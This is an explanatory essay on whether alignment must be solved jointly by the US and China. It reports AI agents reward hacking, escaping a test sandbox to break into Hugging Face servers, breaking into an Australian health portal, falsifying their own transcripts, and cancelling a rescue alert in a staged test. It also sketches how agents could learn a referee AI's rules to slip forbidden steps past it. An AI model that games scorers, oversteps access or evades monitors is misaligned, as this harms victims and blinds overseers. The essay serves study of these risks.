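# Must AI alignment be solved internationally before advanced AI is deployed, and who would coordinate it?

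## What does it mean to solve alignment, and why would borders matter?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals, and respect the limits, that its developers intend. It is difficult because developers shape a modern model's behaviour through training instead of writing it out line by line. They give the model many tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When behaviour the developers did not intend scores well, training strengthens it, sometimes without anyone noticing.

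Governments as well as engineers now argue about alignment. Some people think advanced AI should not be deployed until the United States and China have solved alignment together, because one uncontrolled system anywhere could harm everyone. Others want the leading country to solve it first and keep its lead, or doubt that either rival could verify that the other was keeping its promises. "Advanced AI" can mean frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, which blurs the distinction.

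OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example of misalignment from a boat-racing video game. About a decade ago, an AI player that was rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. In a more recent case from the same essay, OpenAI told an agent (a model that carries out a task step by step on its own, using software tools) to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, obtained the original package, copied it into its answer and earned a high score. In its written reasoning beforehand, it questioned whether this was allowed, then continued, "We just need solve. Fine." AI researchers call this reward hacking. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, uses the term specification gaming for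 shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user meant.

### Misuse, and harm before release

Misuse is a different problem, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. The two problems can overlap, since a model that helps a thief against its developer's rules has also failed to respect a limit. A company can fight misuse by controlling who gets access and what they may ask for, but neither measure helps much when the user means no harm and the model misbehaves on its own. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* describes a small example. A customer's agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, was doing an ordinary task when it exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system and took another member off a waiting list.

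The gym agent was an example of external deployment, in which customers use a model. In internal deployment, the company uses a model itself, for instance to write code or do research. Training and testing come before both, and a model can do damage then too, because it already has tools and sometimes internet access. It may even be more dangerous at that stage, because companies switch off some safeguards during tests to measure what it can really do. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the kind of test described below, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

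A handful of companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their closest Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu, ByteDance and, more recently, the phone maker Xiaomi. The American companies are ahead, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by the American broadcaster VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to an expert comment on Scimex, an Australian science-news service, Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 model already outperforms American competition. Several of the Chinese companies publish their models' trained parameters. Anyone in any country who has the hardware can run or alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them.

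### Two break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, grew out of a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But from 8 July, agents stuck on hopeless tasks left one another messages in a shared store of software packages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, ran code on 41 production servers.

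OpenAI let three outside researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most of these agents did not need to steal an answer, because the group had worked out early on how to generate the flags. But the agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and the investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so breaking into another company's servers did not improve the agents' scores.

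Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. Some of their reasoning shows that they recognized a limit but did not keep to it. One wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized", but a few words later returned to the goal of solving its task. Other agents read the same message board and declined to take part. The definition of alignment includes the word "reliably" because copies of a model can differ in this way. When a company runs thousands of them, good conduct by most may not be enough.

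Hugging Face, meanwhile, did not know who had attacked it. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

The intrusion in Australia happened earlier but came to light later. An experimental OpenAI model, never intended for release, was practising research questions of the kind users ask. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, and OpenAI meant the model to answer it from published statistics. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).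 IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reprints much of the apology, reports that the model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but that OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) noted that this may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website.

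How Australia learned of the intrusion matters as much here as the intrusion itself. OpenAI's staff found it in mid-August while reviewing old training runs. On 10 September they emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's email reported no sign that the model had accessed credentials, a more favourable account than the later apology gave. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

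### What the border changes

By the time of that hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Other developers have the problem too. The Decoder, a German technology site, reports that METR has collected 44 cases, involving several large AI companies, in which agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test or fabricated results.

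An agent with an internet connection can reach a server in Canberra as easily as one in California, but laws do not follow it across borders. When OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki in another incident, Fortune (2026) found that no American statute obliged the company to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office, and two days for the gravest. Australia decided to make reporting compulsory only in November, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). So a government's chance of a prompt warning depended on where the victim was and on the goodwill of a foreign company. Washington and Beijing did not even have a habit of warning each other. They have since agreed to set up an incident channel, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese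 technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger for it.

All this is a good reason to tell foreign governments quickly, but it is weaker evidence that safety has to wait for a treaty. Both intrusions came from one American company, the known damage was modest, and OpenAI could have prevented much of it at home. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI is judging its own tools in hindsight, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the missing safeguard was domestic. The international worry is that the next developer may be less careful or less forthcoming. OpenAI expects many other models, including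 open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Three claims under one slogan

People who say the world must solve alignment before deploying advanced AI may mean any of three things, and arguments for one often don't support the others.

They may mean that a working alignment method must exist and that every frontier developer must use it. This adoption claim follows fairly directly from the thought that a single uncontrolled system could harm everyone, and it does not specify a role for governments. A method could spread because someone published it, because customers insisted on it, or because each country imposed it for its own protection. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls that last route "AI safety in parallel". The U.S. and China would both keep advancing the technology,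 and each would reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did.

The agreement claim, which is stronger, is that governments must come to terms before anyone deploys advanced AI. The main argument for it is competition. Alex Capri, a lecturer in Singapore whom CBS News also cites, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other. If he is right, parallel effort will fall short where safety takes time, since a developer that pauses to test falls behind one that does not. Sheehan would presumably reply that a country has reason enough to avoid being harmed by its own systems. The disagreement depends on how much safety work slows development and how much of the danger falls on the country that creates it.

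Taken literally, the agreement claim has already failed, because companies have been selling frontier models for years. Its defenders must have a more capable future system in mind, and they need to specify which one and what "deploy" covers. Both 2026 break-ins happened during training or testing, so an agreement that took effect at release would not have covered them. An agreement also would not produce the missing science, so two governments could agree on everything and still have no alignment method to give their companies.

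The values claim, that countries must agree on whose laws and values the systems follow, is the least connected of the three to keeping systems under control. Alignment, as defined above, is relative to what the developer intends. A Chinese model that steers away from politics and an American one that discusses it freely can both be perfectly aligned, and the same training technique might work for both. Neither government wants an agent to enter other people's servers without permission, so they can condemn the behaviour that caused the trouble in 2026 without sharing a philosophy. Values still matter when a system obeys. If a government orders a well-aligned model to attack a neighbour's power grid and the model complies, alignment has worked but the neighbour is no safer. A shared alignment method would not remove that danger, and could make the model a more dependable weapon.

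### When would it be solved?

There is no agreed test for whether alignment has been solved. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, which Anthropic described as part of an effort to help the field mature and establish best practices. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that a year later, after the incident, OpenAI conceded that the industry still had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, evaluation or deployment.

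Part of the difficulty is that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The hundredfold difference between the test setting and the ChatGPT setting shows how much behaviour can change with context. The transcripts that evaluators rely on may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

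In the strictest sense, "solved" would mean having a general method that we have good reason to believe will keep working on systems much more capable than any yet tested, and nobody has such a method. A weaker standard is the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that the barriers around it would hold even if it misbehaved, or that its behaviour can be trusted for good reason. Developers can combine these arguments, but should rely less on the first as models become more capable.

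A safety case can be wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, so a reviewer might well have accepted the barrier argument, but the agents then escaped by chaining flaws that nobody knew about. But such a failure shows which assumption was wrong, so the developer can repair that part of the argument or withdraw the system. A regulator can also demand a safety case for one model now, without waiting for a general theory.

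Rules about supervision are weaker still, and involve no claim that a model is aligned. Since the summer, OpenAI has required monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or tests the model with tools, if the model is roughly as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more capable. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

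Much of the dispute over the agreement claim depends on which of these standards its defenders mean. If governments must wait for a general solution, they are agreeing to a halt with no end date, because nobody could say when the condition had been met. If a sound safety case is enough, the arrangement looks more like licensing, and the two governments would have to agree on what a sound case contains and whose experts can read it.

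## Who proposes that the United States and China solve it together, and how?

In September 2025 Thomas Friedman, a foreign affairs columnist at The New York Times, urged the United States and China to build a common set of controls into every AI product that either country makes. His column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, first appeared in the Times. He developed the plan with Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft who later wrote the AI book *Genesis* with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt. Mundie came up with most of the mechanism. Earlier that year, in Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements*, he had asked industry and governments to agree on something like a treaty for the use of AI.

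### The argument from trade

Friedman expects AI to end up in cars, pacemakers and toasters, all of them online and collecting data. He asks readers to imagine breaking a hip and hearing that the best replacement in the world is Chinese, with software that studies the patient's body and adjusts how the patient walks. He would refuse it unless the United States and China had agreed on ethical rules for such devices. He cites TikTok as a precedent. In 2020 Trump demanded that its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sell the app, saying it collected personal data that could reach Beijing. Once every product collects data as TikTok does, Friedman argues, neither country will trust the other's products, and trade will shrink to American soybeans and Chinese soy sauce. Mundie told Starling Insights, which publishes on risk and governance, that a country that responds to distrust only with bans is heading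 for economic self-sufficiency and more instability.

DataGovHub (2025), a research centre at George Washington University, warned that the rivalry between the United States and China may divide the world into competing blocs, each with its own AI products and governance.

The step from distrust to alignment is weaker, because better alignment would not make an American patient trust a Chinese manufacturer. A Chinese artificial hip that does exactly what its maker intends is aligned, but the patient could still have good reason to refuse it. Trump likewise complained that TikTok might serve Beijing too well. Mundie deliberately treats distrust and misalignment together. He told the podcast host Lynn Thoman, in *AI Will Transform the World*, that talk about safety and alignment is really about trust.

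Friedman's two other reasons for cooperation bear more directly on safety. Capable AI could give thieves and terrorists powers that no police force has ever faced, and it may come to act on its own. As evidence of the second risk, he cites a staged test by researchers working with Anthropic. They told leading models that an executive who planned to replace them was unconscious in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. More than half of the models cancelled the rescue alert, although they had been told to cancel only false alarms.

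### The adjudicator, step by step

Mundie argues that only AI can regulate AI, because human oversight is too slow. His "trust adjudicator" would be part of every AI-enabled system that the United States, China and any country that joined them built together. It would judge each action before the system carried it out, whether a person or the machine had started it. In *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, a talk that Joly MacFie transcribed, one of the two men describes the adjudicator as a wrapper around an existing AI. The wrapper has access to both what goes in and what the AI is trying to send out.

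Suppose someone in Ohio asks an AI agent to move money out of a relative's account. The agent drafts the transfer, and the adjudicator intercepts it. Since the agent is operating in the United States, the adjudicator checks the transfer against written American laws on theft and fraud. If no written law covers the case, it falls back on what Mundie calls doxa, an ancient Greek term for beliefs that a community shares, such as honesty, fairness and respect for life. The transfer goes ahead only if it passes and the adjudicator signs it.

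The rules would come from a "giant curated wiki". Each participating country would choose people to write its own page, and nobody would negotiate over the contents. Neither China nor the United States would have to adopt the other's law. An AI working in either country would apply the rules on that country's page.

Unwritten rules are harder to specify, so Mundie and some colleagues tried teaching them through fables. About six months before the column appeared, they trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it some basic moral reasoning, the way children get it from stories. Mundie called the experiment small but promising. Friedman doesn't name the countries or give any scores, so we can't judge how promising it was.

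Even an excellent score would have shown only that a model can recognise right and wrong. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were doing something wrong and continued. But a referee's job is mostly to recognise violations, so the experiment is better evidence about a possible adjudicator than about an agent with its own task to complete.

The definition of doxa is also somewhat unclear. Friedman calls them universal, but also defines them as what a particular community believes. The summary of Mundie (2025) in *An Interview with Craig Mundie* describes them as cultural norms and treats "natural law" as a separate standard. If doxa are cultural, fables from two countries may teach different lessons, and the adjudicator would need to know which country's stories to follow.

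Mundie would copy the structure of American and Soviet arms control to build this system. One working group would apply the system to different models and platforms, another would draft the legal framework, and a third would handle diplomacy and bring in other countries. Anyone who wanted to trade with this zone of trusted AI, or connect systems to it, would have to comply. By January 2026 the framework had become part of a Stanford University research initiative, according to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026).

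The plan would require joint engineering on a very large scale. It also comes close to requiring joint alignment research, because someone would have to work out how to make the referee reliable, and the technical working group is the obvious candidate.

### Would the referee need to be aligned already?

The adjudicator would itself be an AI. To decide whether a payment is fraud or a command is a break-in, it would have to interpret the situation correctly, apply a rule that people wrote for other people, and keep doing so while a possibly more capable system tries to get past it. Developers who could build such an adjudicator would already have solved much of alignment. If they can't build it, the two countries will be relying on one unreliable system to control another.

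The adjudicator would have an easier job than the AIs it checks, though. It needs no tools, internet access or projects of its own. It only has to answer yes or no, and testers can try it on a great many cases before anyone relies on it. Mundie told Thoman that he sees ways to build special AIs tuned to protect human civilisation, which is the nearest he comes to answering the objection. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have flagged the Hugging Face agents before they broke in, which gives some support to a modest version of this idea. An imperfect checker can be well worth having. But OpenAI's monitors alert people, who can then look for themselves, whereas the adjudicator would decide alone, in every connected device.

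Other systems would also have a reason to study the adjudicator. The July agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked, and an adjudicator is a kind of scorer. An agent that has learned what the adjudicator will sign could split a forbidden job into steps that each look innocent. The adjudicator would also need information about who had given permission for what, because the commands that OpenAI's model ran on the Australian Medicare portal might have been legal if the agency's own technician had run them.

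Friedman concedes that the plan "may be impossible", because the machines may already be smart enough to evade ethical controls, and Mundie told Thoman that nobody has a solution to the trust question yet. Friedman and Mundie's plan is a framework for applying a solution once somebody finds one.

The design also offers the least protection against the people Friedman worries about most. A manufacturer will accept the wrapper because it wants to sell artificial hips in Ohio, but a criminal has no interest in trade privileges and can run an open-weight model without the wrapper. Banks and power companies could help by refusing any command that lacked a signature, but hackers are practiced at getting past such refusals.

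### Who would certify it?

Neither man names a certifying body. *Co-Evolution with AI*, on Daniel Faggella's podcast, comes closest to an answer. It summarizes Mundie's view as that companies, under commercial pressure, would lay the foundation by working together across borders, and regulators would come later. Yet Mundie also told Thoman that society can't leave each developer to decide what rules its AI follows. The two positions are compatible if companies build the mechanism and governments write the rules.

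The patient with the broken hip still has to believe that the factory installed a genuine adjudicator, that no later update changed it, and that nobody hid a back door in it. Shifting her doubts from the hip to the adjudicator may be progress, since experts can examine one adjudicator more thoroughly than ten thousand products. But neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to accept the other's word that the adjudicator was sound, so experts from both countries would need to inspect it, perhaps in a joint laboratory. The better they understood it, the better they could also advise their own governments on how to fool it.

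### Whose values?

To handle conflicting laws, Friedman wants any AI to obey the rules of its host country, wherever its developer is and wherever it runs. This works well enough for a hip in Ohio, but less well when an action involves two countries. Suppose a student in Shanghai asks a model on a Californian server about a subject that models may not discuss under Chinese rules but may under American law. Friedman's wording seems to favour Chinese rules, because the student is in China. When an agent in one country acts on a computer in another, as OpenAI's did in Australia, it is unclear which country is the host. The wiki would need another page on which country's law applies, and the governments would have to negotiate that page.

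Such conflicts would be common. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Christina Knight and Scott Singer point out that Beijing has historically prioritized "content security", or stopping AI from producing politically sensitive or ideologically undesirable material. China's page would include that rule alongside the ban on fraud, and the adjudicator would enforce both. American engineers who helped build the adjudicator would therefore have helped build a very thorough censorship system. American and European law are not safe fallbacks either. Mathias Risse of Harvard argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that none of the three major regimes for regulating AI genuinely serves human rights.

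Friedman begins his column by asking for a common ethical architecture, but under the mechanism, each country would apply its own rules through a shared system. The rules would be common only where national laws overlap, as with laws against murder, theft and fraud.

Bill Bishop argues in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with OpenAI's model Astra for his China newsletter, that the United States and China don't need a common political system or regulatory philosophy to work together. He proposes that they work on dangers that would hurt both and that neither can fully guard against alone. That seems right for criminals and runaway agents. It doesn't help when a government itself orders an attack, because a state can exempt its own armed forces and spies from its laws, and the adjudicator would then sign.

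### The narrower case of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 technology companies. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic wanted defenders to have time to repair their systems first. Friedman (2026) set out three steps that Mundie considered urgent in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*. First, governments and companies should control the release of such models so that only responsible users get them. Second, they should use the delay to give defensive tools to operators of critical infrastructure. Third, the United States should work with China and other responsible countries to build protected spaces inside the main networks, where trusted organisations could move their most important services.

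Mundie gave his reasons a month later in another Friedman column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), just before Trump travelled to Beijing. He said the two governments had for years planted malicious software in each other's networks, but neither used it to cause a blackout because the other could do the same. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter a small gang that needs only an AI agent, a little money and almost no expertise. Because American and Chinese companies were the first to make such agents, he argued, the two countries should lead in controlling who gets them and in building defences, "if only on this narrow issue". He compared this to Nixon and Mao's cooperation against the Soviet Union.

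Doxa, the wiki and the question of values are no longer part of Mundie's proposal, nor is anything resembling alignment research. He now asks for joint control and joint defence, mostly against misuse, although the April column also counts autonomous AIs among the possible attackers. This is much easier for both governments to want, because neither gains when a gang can switch off a city, but it may not be much easier to do. The skills that make these agents dangerous in criminals' hands are also useful to each state's own hackers, and a country that designs protected networks with its rival reveals where its critical services are. Control over release also lasts only until somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

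*Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, attacked the April column harshly and sometimes personally. Two of its criticisms deserve an answer. The first, that Friedman relied on a single technical adviser, is fair, because apart from Anthropic's own announcement, Mundie was his only technical source for a very large claim. The second is that his call for cooperation contradicted Washington's move to restrict chip exports to China that same week. The two are in some tension but not contradictory, since governments often negotiate with countries they are also trying to hold back.

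Robert Wright wrote in his NonZero Newsletter that after Mythos the calls for cooperation came mainly from "old timers" such as Friedman, The Economist and himself. By the autumn, others had joined them. In September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that the two had plenty to talk about. Gina Raimondo (2026), who had been Biden's commerce secretary, wanted the United States to win on the technology while working with China on the risks, a position she set out in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*.

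Friedman became more alarmed. In *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, published just before the September summit in Washington, he asked the two countries to begin defending critical infrastructure together immediately, and then to agree with their companies on internal guardrails that would stop AI systems from causing catastrophes on their own. He wanted AI development to slow down until they had such an agreement. This is close to the agreement claim, but in the same column he wrote that it would take a miracle for the two governments to agree to collaborate that deeply.

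### Talks, testing methods and minimum safeguards

As Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan helped to obtain the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi said that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Almost no reasonable person disagrees with that, yet the statement took more than a year to negotiate. In his Project Syndicate essay *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) proposes regular talks between senior officials while both countries go on competing for the lead in AI. He thinks meetings of academics and business people are useful but can't replace talks between governments.

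Sullivan asks only for communication. He lists misaligned AI among the dangers to discuss, though as a more distant one than terrorism or accidental escalation, and proposes no joint or parallel research on it. He gives several reasons to doubt the arms-control model that Mundie relies on. Algorithms can't be counted the way missiles can, and the same AI model can serve both a laboratory and an attacker. The threats come from private groups and the AI systems themselves as well as from states. Competing companies develop AI in America, so officials can't bargain on their own. Nuclear negotiators also basically knew what the weapon could do, whereas experts disagree by decades about how fast AI will advance.

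Knight and Singer, who go into more technical detail, propose that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. The countries could discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses, and how to use other AI models in place of some human testers. They could compare procedures for experiments that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous substances, including which harmless substances can stand in for the real ones. They could also discuss content filters and other safeguards outside the model. They would keep secret the most effective attacks and anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

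Knight and Singer have evidence that the subject is worth discussing. American government researchers found that standard tricks for getting round safety controls drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones. The figures come from a rival country, but any Chinese laboratory can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its models. Knight and Singer also describe a case in which countries arrived at similar rules without a joint project. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and brought its rules, at least on paper, close to those of Europe and North America.

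That example fits their proposal, which amounts to parallel research with coordinated methods. They want the two sides to reach an understanding on research priorities, after which each would test and protect its own models. The proposal doesn't include joint alignment research, because developers align a model by changing its internals and the proposal excludes those from cooperation. Two countries could therefore follow the advice fully and become much better at detecting a misaligned model without knowing how to make an aligned one.

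Thomas Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, would include the rest of the world. His August essay with the Asia Research Institute in Singapore and the South China Morning Post, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026), supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, an idea from a report by the Strategic Foresight Group. States would agree on which risks count as extreme, on minimum safeguards, and on how to respond together when something goes wrong. He thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, as it was for the ozone layer and the spread of nuclear weapons.

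The compact doesn't include joint alignment research either, but it would require more than communication because every country would have to meet the minimum. Greminger doesn't specify what that minimum would be. Chemists could tell the ozone treaty's signatories which substances to give up. Nobody can yet draw up a similar list for a highly capable AI system with the same confidence, so a compact written now would have to rely on existing safeguards, such as testing, monitoring and prompt warnings when they fail.

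## Is it enough if one country solves alignment?

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier can't keep anyone from using. A stable climate is the usual example. Whether one country can supply such a good alone depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. If the participants contribute x₁ to xₙ, the supply of a best-shot good is the largest contribution, max(x₁, …, xₙ). The supply of a weakest-link good is the smallest, min(x₁, …, xₙ), just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

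If one laboratory discovers a reliable alignment method, failed attempts elsewhere don't make it less reliable. But the method only makes a system safe if the developers use it, so safety in practice depends heavily on whoever is least careful.

Polio shows how different best-shot and weakest-link goods can be. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), counts the knowledge of how to make polio vaccines as a best-shot good. An American charity paid for the research, mainly with Americans in mind, and the whole world uses the results. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because it can spread again from the last country that has it. When Barrett was writing, half a century after the first polio vaccine, the World Health Organization was still trying to eradicate polio. He later organized his book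 *Why Cooperate?* around the distinction, and its table of contents lists single best efforts as goods that states can supply "unilaterally or minilaterally", that is, alone or in a small group.

### Who pays, and who holds out

Hirshleifer found that free-riding is worst in the best-shot part, because anyone who expects somebody else to succeed can save the expense. With a weakest-link good, a participant who slacks lowers the whole supply to their own level and suffers for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for it.

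Barrett explains that the country with the most to gain from a discovery will probably pay for it, even if every other country free-rides, when its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The United States was in that position with polio, but no rich country is with most tropical diseases, so research on them is poor. Alignment seems closer to polio, at least for today's models, because a company whose agents break into strangers' servers has a commercial reason to fix them. Nobody sells superintelligence yet, so work on a method for aligning it may get much less money than it should.

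Weakest-link problems are also harder to solve than the theory suggests. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to follow, since everyone could then stop vaccinating. The campaign still nearly failed, because some poor countries lacked the means and rich ones were reluctant to contribute voluntarily. Foreign aid to the campaign totaled $98 million, against estimated benefits of $1.35 billion a year. Barrett adds that if a country would rather keep the disease than pay to eliminate it, even after all the others had acted, eradication becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The last developer to align its models could easily be in that position if its rivals' caution gives it a chance to overtake them.

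*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), the fullest treatment of that idea, implies that one country's work is enough for some parts of AI safety but not others. It classes technical breakthroughs as best-shot goods, which depend on the most successful single effort. It classes basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link good, which depends on the least safe place where people build or use AI. Shared testing standards need everyone's combined effort. Researchers in China, Europe, the United States and the Gulf wrote the paper together. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* discusses a 2024 meeting in Venice between Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio.

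They conclude that markets underpay for safety because it is a public good, so a company bears the cost of precautions that benefit everybody. But they warn that calling safety a global responsibility can weaken the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems. They also think international negotiations over something a single company can do would waste time. Their position is more careful than that of *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which argues that cooperation is "the most rational choice" because no country can meet global challenges alone. Some global problems have best-shot solutions, where one successful effort is enough for everyone, and those may need no international agreement.

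### Five developers

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent.

| Illustrative case | Calculation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a reliable method | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 1 − 0.98⁴ | 7.8% |
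| That developer's systems also halve the risk from the other four | 1 − 0.99⁴ | 3.9% |
| All five adopt the method | 1 − 1⁵ | 0% |

A perfect solution that stays in one country removes less than a fifth of the danger. Each developer who adopts the method helps a little even if the others don't, so alignment isn't a pure weakest-link good. But only full adoption removes the risk altogether, and this matters a great deal if the 2 per cent is a yearly figure, because a risk of 3.9 per cent a year adds up to about 33 per cent over ten years.

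The developers' failures may not be independent. Developers train their models in similar ways and read the same research, so their systems may share a flaw. In the extreme case, where all five fail together or not at all, the joint risk at the start is only 2 per cent, but making one developer safe doesn't reduce it, since the other four still share the flaw. The zero in the table also assumes a perfect method. If all five developers adopted a method with a hidden flaw, they would all fail for the same reason, and none would be able to help.

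Developers also react to one another. If the first developer's success makes the other four hurry, and each of their risks rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the joint risk returns to 9.6 per cent, which cancels the benefit of the first developer's perfect solution.

### Can it be published, and will it work elsewhere?

One country's solution would be enough if its developers could publish it without doing harm, if it worked on other developers' models without much delay or loss of performance, and if rivals adopted it before deploying the systems that need it.

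Some kinds of safety work are easy to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda by scientists from several countries, points to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards. It suggests AI developers could likewise cooperate on some risk evaluations and risk-management standards, which give a competitor little advantage. Alignment methods are harder to share. Blomquist and colleagues put alignment research among the areas most tightly coupled with progress in capability, so publishing it may also help a rival build stronger models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes publishing the insights that matter for safety and licensing commercially valuable by-products to member states, which only works where researchers can separate the two. If a government keeps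 the whole method secret instead, the outcome is the second row of the table, or the third at best.

No one can yet test whether a solution to alignment would transfer to other countries, because none exists, but current safety training offers some hints. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared how often 26 models refused sensitive questions and harmless ones. The gap between the two rates varied widely across models and had no clear relation to model size. In two model families, it grew with each further stage of training. Refusals therefore seem to depend more on the training recipe than on size, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to share a recipe. But the recipe also led models to withhold answers they had computed correctly internally, and a rival who copied it would copy that fault too.

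A method that works on chatbots may not work on agents. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can make an agent less safe, citing an experiment that involved deleting accounts. According to the paper, whether an action is safe depends on what the user intended and authorized, and no amount of training on inputs and outputs will help if the input contains neither. A developer could presumably add that information to the input, but it would not have been enough to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because some of them had already worked out that they probably lacked permission.

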